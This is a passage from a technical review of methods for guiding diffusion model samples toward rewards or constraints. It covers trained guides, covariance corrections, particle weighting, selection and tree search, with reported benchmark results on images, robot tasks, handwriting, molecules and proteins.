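In two-dimensional examples, Lu and colleagues found that CEP reproduced the target better than squared-error guidance or DPS, especially when the reward was strong. On the nine robot running and hopping tasks, their method, Q-guided policy optimisation (QGPO), averaged 86.6, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser. This result is harder to interpret because the guide's training is only one of several differences between the methods. QGPO chooses one action at a time using a learned estimate of each action's long-term value,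 while Diffuser generates a whole plan.

The ImageNet comparison changed only the training loss. With a class-conditional model at 256 by 256 pixels and 250 steps, FID was 4.74 for CEP and 4.59 for ordinary classifier guidance. A perfectly trained classifier has no averaging error for CEP to remove, so the theory predicts nearly equal scores.

CEP also has drawbacks that a training-free guide avoids. A new guide must be trained for every new reward or reward strength. Multiplying a trained guide's gradient by a scale brings back the scaling error, and Lu and colleagues tune such a scale when they guide images towards a colour. For robots, the method needs several actions from the same state, but recorded data usually contain only one, so Lu and colleagues use actions generated by the diffusion model.

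### Smoother classifiers

CEP trains the guide's values rather than its gradient, so the gradient can be badly wrong even when the training loss is small. Classifiers can have the same problem, so Sahu and colleagues recommend training methods that make them smoother. They cite earlier work that reached a similar conclusion after finding that off-the-shelf classifiers were often poorly calibrated.

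Averaging a classifier's log-probability over small random changes to its input suppresses fine ripples and leaves gentle variation almost unchanged. If the changes are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the average multiplies a ripple sin(nx) by exp(−n²s²/2). For s = 0.05, a ripple with n = 100 shrinks to about four millionths of its height, while a variation with n = 1 loses about 0.1 percent. Averaging also blurs any real boundary between classes that is narrower than about 0.05, and it can't correct a broad error, such as identifying a bird by the branch it sits on.

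### Learning to satisfy a hard constraint

In *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, Guo, Tang and Xu (2026) train a guide for absolute requirements, such as keeping a route out of a locked room. Let S be the set of allowed samples and h(x_t) the probability that an unguided run continuing from x_t finishes in S. If exp J is 1 inside S and 0 outside, then E[exp J | x_t] = h(x_t), so exact guidance is ∇ log h(x_t).

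Their first loss needs only unguided runs of the existing diffusion model. It labels every noisy sample in a run with 1 if the run finishes in S and 0 if it doesn't, then trains a network ℓ by squared error:

loss = E Σ_t ( ℓ(x_t) − 1_S(x_0) )²

Squared error gives the right average here because the label is exp J rather than J. The paper calls this a martingale loss because h stays constant on average during an unguided run.

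Guidance divides the gradient ∇h by h, so small errors in h matter most where success is unlikely. If h is 0.001, an error of 0.001 in the network's output barely affects the loss but can double the estimate of h or reduce it to zero. Guo and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict ∇h directly. At each step the sampler adds noise σ_t z, which changes h by about σ_t z·∇h. Multiplying that change by z/σ_t gives z(z·∇h), whose average is ∇h. The method recovers the gradient from how h and the sample vary together, which the paper calls their covariation.

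With steps of finite size, the average is the slope of h smoothed over the noise added in one step, so short ripples in h largely cancel. But a single training example typically has an error √(d+1) times the length of ∇h, or about 27 times for a HalfCheetah plan with 736 numbers, so the second network needs enough examples to average this error out.

The training runs also have to reach S. If one unguided run in 1,000 does so, collecting 1,000 successful examples takes about a million runs. These examples are already valid samples with no guidance error. Training is worthwhile for a user who needs many more samples, because each further one takes a single guided run.

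Only exact guidance satisfies the constraint with probability one. Guo and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the learned sampler's output and the correct conditional distribution in terms of the errors in the score and the guide. Samples from the correct distribution never violate the constraint, so the learned sampler's violation rate can't exceed that distance. A distance of 0.01 would still allow a violation rate of up to 1%.

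### Accounting for uncertainty about the clean sample

Training-free methods can correct part of the error. In the Gaussian example, dividing y − m by σ² + s² instead of σ² makes DPS guidance exact. With σ = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the multiplier falls from 100 to 3.85, which removes the 26-fold overshoot in any number of dimensions.

The variance doesn't need to be known precisely. An estimate of 0.4 for s would leave the guidance about 1.5 times too strong.

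If a matrix A turns the image into its measurement, then under a Gaussian posterior with covariance Σ, the measurement has mean Am and covariance AΣAᵀ + σ²I. Holding Σ fixed, the gradient with respect to m becomes

corrected gradient = Aᵀ (AΣAᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − Am)

where DPS uses Aᵀ(y − Am)/σ². The network already supplies Σ, because the derivative of the denoised estimate is proportional to it. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the full matrix has about 39 billion entries. An iterative solver avoids storing them, since it needs only products of Σ with vectors, but each product requires another backward pass through the network. All such corrections also depend on an accurate denoised estimate, which favours networks that predict clean data over those that predict noise.

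The correction is much less reliable when there are several separate possibilities for the clean sample. In the example with two routes around an obstacle, the corrected guidance still pulls a sample between the routes towards the middle 0.99 times as strongly as the score pushes it away, compared with 100 times for plain DPS. The score eventually moves the sample away from the middle, but perhaps not until the noise variance has fallen to about 0.01. By then, only about 27 of the 1,000 steps remain on Ho and colleagues' schedule, and a sampler with fewer steps might finish inside the obstacle.

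Another option, used by the earlier method LGD-MC, is to draw several guesses of the clean sample from a Gaussian around m and average the reward over them. Ren and colleagues object that no number of draws helps if the true posterior has several peaks, because the Gaussian has only one.

Even with a correct Gaussian, such averages give inaccurate guidance in high dimensions. Averaging J gives squared-error guidance, which has the same 26-fold overshoot as DPS in the Gaussian example. Averaging exp J would be correct with unlimited draws, but with 100 dimensions and 1,000 draws, the guess closest to y gets nearly all the weight. The resulting guidance is still roughly 20 times too strong and also has a large random error. The closed formula avoids this error because it computes the average instead of estimating it from draws.

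### Taking another denoising step first

Ren and colleagues average over possible next steps of the sampler instead. From x_t they draw M versions of the slightly cleaner sample x_{t−1}, compute the denoised estimate for each, and average the guide's value over these estimates. They then differentiate the average with respect to x_t and rescale the gradient as in Yang and colleagues' spherical constraint.

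The method rests on the identity

E[J(x_0) | x_t] = E[ E[J(x_0) | x_{t−1}] | x_t ]

so its target is the average of J and not log E[exp J | x_t]. A single step also resolves little of the uncertainty. For Gaussian data with variance 1 and α_t = 0.5, one of 100 steps accounts for about 5 percent of the posterior variance, and the rest still lies behind the new denoised estimates. Ren and colleagues prove that their method has a smaller upper bound on the error than DPS. This does not guarantee that the error itself is smaller.

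The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. One experiment used a model that draws Chinese characters in a chosen person's handwriting. The guide concerned only which character to draw, so ideally it would not change the handwriting. Separate classifiers judged the character and the handwriting.

| Method and guidance scale | Correct character (%) | Correct handwriting (%) |
|---|---|---|
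| No guidance | 82.7 | 89.9 |
| Spherical constraint, 0.01 | 92.7 | 54.3 |
| Spherical constraint, 0.5 | 99.9 | 16.6 |
| Extra step, 0.01 | 98.1 | 88.8 |
| Extra step, 0.5 | 99.9 | 75.6 |

The same nominal scale may not give both methods the same guidance strength, because the new method varies its scale during sampling. A difference in strength can't explain the results at 0.01, where the new method got both the character and the handwriting right more often. Since both methods fix the length of the gradient, the improvement must come largely from its direction.

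On ImageNet photographs, the extra step reduced the spherical constraint's FID from 23.6 to 19.3 for inpainting and from 45.3 to 41.7 for deblurring. LGD-MC scored 28.7 and 50.4. In molecular design, the extra step brought molecules closer to the target than the spherical constraint did for all six properties, and for five of them the molecules were more often stable. A separate predictor measured the properties, so the improvement is less likely to come from exploiting the guide.

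Ren and colleagues used M = 3 in most tests and found little further benefit from larger values. At M = 3, the sampler completed 1.7 steps per second, compared with 4.8 for DPS.

### Weighting and resampling particles

Particle methods keep the approximate gradient but correct for its effect afterwards. Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, introduced the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, which runs K samples, called particles, side by side. At each step it does the following:

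1. Choose K particles at random from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights, so that promising particles may appear several times and others vanish.
2. Move each particle by a DPS step.
3. Give each one a new weight.

Write p for the density of an unguided step, r for that of the guided step, and e_t for exp J evaluated at the denoised estimate of x_t. The weight for a move from x_{t+1} to x_t is

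w_t = [ p(x_t | x_{t+1}) / r(x_t | x_{t+1}) ] · [ e_t / e_{t+1} ]

The first factor reduces the weight of a particle that guidance pushed somewhere an unguided step would rarely go. The second measures whether the expected reward improved. Multiplying the weights over a whole run, including a starting weight e_T, cancels every e_t except the last:

total weight = exp J(x_0) · Π_t p(x_t | x_{t+1}) / r(x_t | x_{t+1})

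At the final step no noise remains, so the denoised estimate is the sample itself and e_0 is exactly exp J(x_0). The ratio p/r corrects for drawing runs from the guided sampler rather than the unguided one, and exp J then reweights them as the target requires. Poor approximations at earlier steps therefore affect how many particles the method needs, but not the distribution it approaches as K grows. With K = 1 there are no other particles to weight against, so the weights have no effect and the method reduces to DPS.

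The result is exact only relative to the distribution the trained diffusion model produces. If the model's unguided plans sometimes cross walls, the particle method reproduces these errors.

In two-dimensional tests with an exact score, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of particles, so halving the typical error took four times as many particles. DPS had a substantial error that more samples did not reduce. On handwritten digits, 64 particles brought accuracy close to 100 percent, though Wu and colleagues measured accuracy with the same classifier that guided the samples.

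Wu and colleagues also designed proteins around a fixed functional fragment, using 8 particles. Their method beat RFdiffusion, a model trained specifically for such tasks, on 11 of 24 problems and lost on 11, and both methods failed completely on the other 2. Excluding those 2, it won 9 of the 12 problems with proteins shorter than 100 amino acids but only 2 of the 10 with longer ones. They suspect that the underlying diffusion model, which is weaker on long proteins, caused this difference.

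### Why the weights collapse

In high dimensions, a few particles tend to carry nearly all the weight. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with variance V, K weighted particles are equivalent to about K exp(−V) equally weighted ones. If each dimension independently adds 0.05 to V, then V is 5 in 100 dimensions, and 1,000 weighted particles are equivalent to about 7 equally weighted ones. In 400 dimensions V is 20, and one particle holds nearly all the weight.

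Resampling spreads the loss of effective particles over many steps. If 100 steps share a variance of 20 equally, each step reduces the effective number of particles by about 18 percent. But this works only when a particle's early weight predicts its final one, and the early weights come from the reward of an average sample. Resampling on misleading weights deletes particles that would have turned out well and fills the population with copies of a few ancestors.

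A particle method also can't recover a possibility that none of its particles represents. In the two-cluster test, DPS put only 0.93 percent of its samples in a cluster that should have received half. If a sampler draws 8 such samples and weights them at the end, 93 percent of its runs contain nothing from that cluster. With 64 samples, 55 percent of runs still miss it. The weights only compare existing particles, so the sampler still selects one even if all of them are in the wrong place.

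Better intermediate weights reduce the number of particles needed. *Generative diffusion posterior sampling for informative likelihoods* (2025) proposes a new sequence of weights and reports larger effective sample sizes, particularly when the measurement is an outlier. *Reverse Diffusion Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2025) estimates the weights at each step by drawing extra random samples. It therefore doesn't need the reward of a denoised estimate, but it adds a sampling loop inside the main one. The computational hardness result of Gupta and colleagues implies that no choice of weights makes the method fast for all data.

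### Choosing among unguided samples

The simplest way to avoid a bad gradient is to draw N plans without guidance, score each finished plan and keep the best. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be all-or-nothing.

The cost depends on how rare good plans are. If an unguided plan succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first success comes on draw n is p(1−p)^(n−1), and the average number of draws is

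Σ_n n p (1−p)^(n−1) = 1/p

If a sampled plan succeeds with probability p = 1/1,000, getting one success takes 1,000 plans on average, or 20,000 network evaluations at 20 denoising steps per plan. A 95 percent chance of at least one success requires about 3,000 plans.

Rejection sampling can also sample exactly from the distribution reweighted by exp J. It accepts each unguided sample with probability exp(J − J_max), where J_max is the highest possible reward. *Conditioning diffusion models by explicit forward-backward bridging* (2024) notes that correcting unguided samples only at the end is inefficient because few of them fit the condition. In the Gaussian example with d = 100 and s = 0.5, rejection would need about 10⁹² attempts per accepted sample, while covariance-corrected guidance solves the same problem exactly in one run. Rejection is therefore impractical for reconstructing a detailed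 image, but it can work well when the condition constrains little of the sample.

Lu and colleagues' robot results allow a rough comparison of selection with guidance. SfBC draws 32 unguided actions and picks one at random, with higher odds for actions with higher estimated value. Diffusion-QL trains its diffusion policy with the value estimate's gradient, then chooses among 50 actions in a similar way.

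| Method | Actions drawn | Running and hopping | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SfBC, selection only | 32 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| QGPO, guidance only | 1 | 86.6 | 78.3 |
| Diffusion-QL, with selection | 50 | 86.3 | 25.8 |
| Diffusion-QL, without selection | 1 | 75.6 | 26.5 |

QGPO beat SfBC with only one candidate action, but the two also learn their value estimates differently. The two Diffusion-QL rows better isolate the effect of selection, which added 10.7 points on the running and hopping tasks and nothing on AntMaze, perhaps because the value estimates there were too poor to identify good actions. All these methods choose one action at a time, and an AntMaze action has 8 numbers, so the results may not extend to whole plans, which have hundreds.

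### How far selection can exploit the reward model

Selection still favours samples that the reward model overrates, but there is a limit to the damage. If a fraction q of unguided plans has some defect, the chosen plan has it with probability at most

1 − (1−q)^N ≤ Nq

because at least one of the N plans must have the defect. Following a gradient has no comparable limit, since it can create kinds of plans that the unguided planner would almost never produce.

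The limit can be high. At least about 7 percent of Diffuser's plans in the largest maze seem to cross walls. If the reward model always scored those plans higher than the others, perhaps because cutting through a wall shortens the path, and if wall crossings occurred independently across plans, choosing the best of 32 would return a plan that crosses a wall 90 percent of the time. If the scores were unrelated to whether a plan crosses walls, the rate would stay at 7 percent.

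A separate check for wall crossings would remove this problem, and the planner would have to draw only about 8 percent more plans on average to replace the rejected ones. It would have to draw more for difficult pairs of start and goal, and selection does not help if every plan for a pair is bad.

### Searching a tree of plans

Jeon and colleagues' Tree-guided Diffusion Planner combines selection with guidance. It first generates a varied set of complete plans, the parents. It then takes partial plans from them, adds some noise and denoises them again with guidance to produce branches. Finally, it searches the tree for the highest-scoring plan.

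To keep the parents varied, the planner adds a force that pushes them apart during denoising. It applies this force only to features for which the guide's gradient is zero, such as a robot arm's joint angles when the guide measures the position of a block. When the reward is all-or-nothing, guidance contributes nothing, so the method depends on variety and selection.

When a nearby goal has a small reward and a distant one has a large reward, a guided sample may settle on the nearby goal even with better gradients. The search addresses this failure by keeping a varied set of parents, which has a chance of including both goals. This fits the method's large advantage over guided Diffuser in the mazes with hidden gold.

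But the tree still uses inexact guidance, because its branches follow the guide's gradient. The force between plans also pushes them in ways the data distribution doesn't justify, so it could itself lead to infeasible plans. Choosing the final plan by score has the same weakness as any other selection by score.

### Costs and remaining failures

The methods differ most in what makes them computationally demanding. A trained guide is efficient for someone who makes the same request many times, while selection suits a single request that unguided samples meet fairly often.

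| Method | Main cost | Effect of dimension | Main remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive guide | New training for each reward | More directions in which slopes can be wrong | Rare rewards and wrong slopes |
| Hard-constraint guide | About 1/p unguided runs per successful training example | Noise in gradient examples grows like √d | Violations from errors in the learned guide |
| Covariance correction | Extra backward passes at each step | Full covariance has d² entries | Separate possibilities |
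| Extra denoising step | 2.8 times slower than DPS with three draws | More uncertainty left after one step if d adds independent detail | Averages J instead of exp J |
| Particles | K guided runs | K can grow exponentially | Possibilities that no particle represents |
| Selection | About 1/p unguided runs | None directly, but p often falls exponentially | Errors in the reward model |
| Tree search | Many plans and guided branches | More plans needed to cover the alternatives | Gradient errors and errors in the score used for selection |

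The number of draws that selection needs depends on how likely each draw is to succeed, not on dimension alone. A long plan that has to avoid one obstacle may succeed half the time, so two draws are enough on average. If it has to meet 20 independent requirements, each with a probability of one half, the average rises to about a million. Even inexact guidance can then save a great deal of computation, provided that something other than the guide checks the result.
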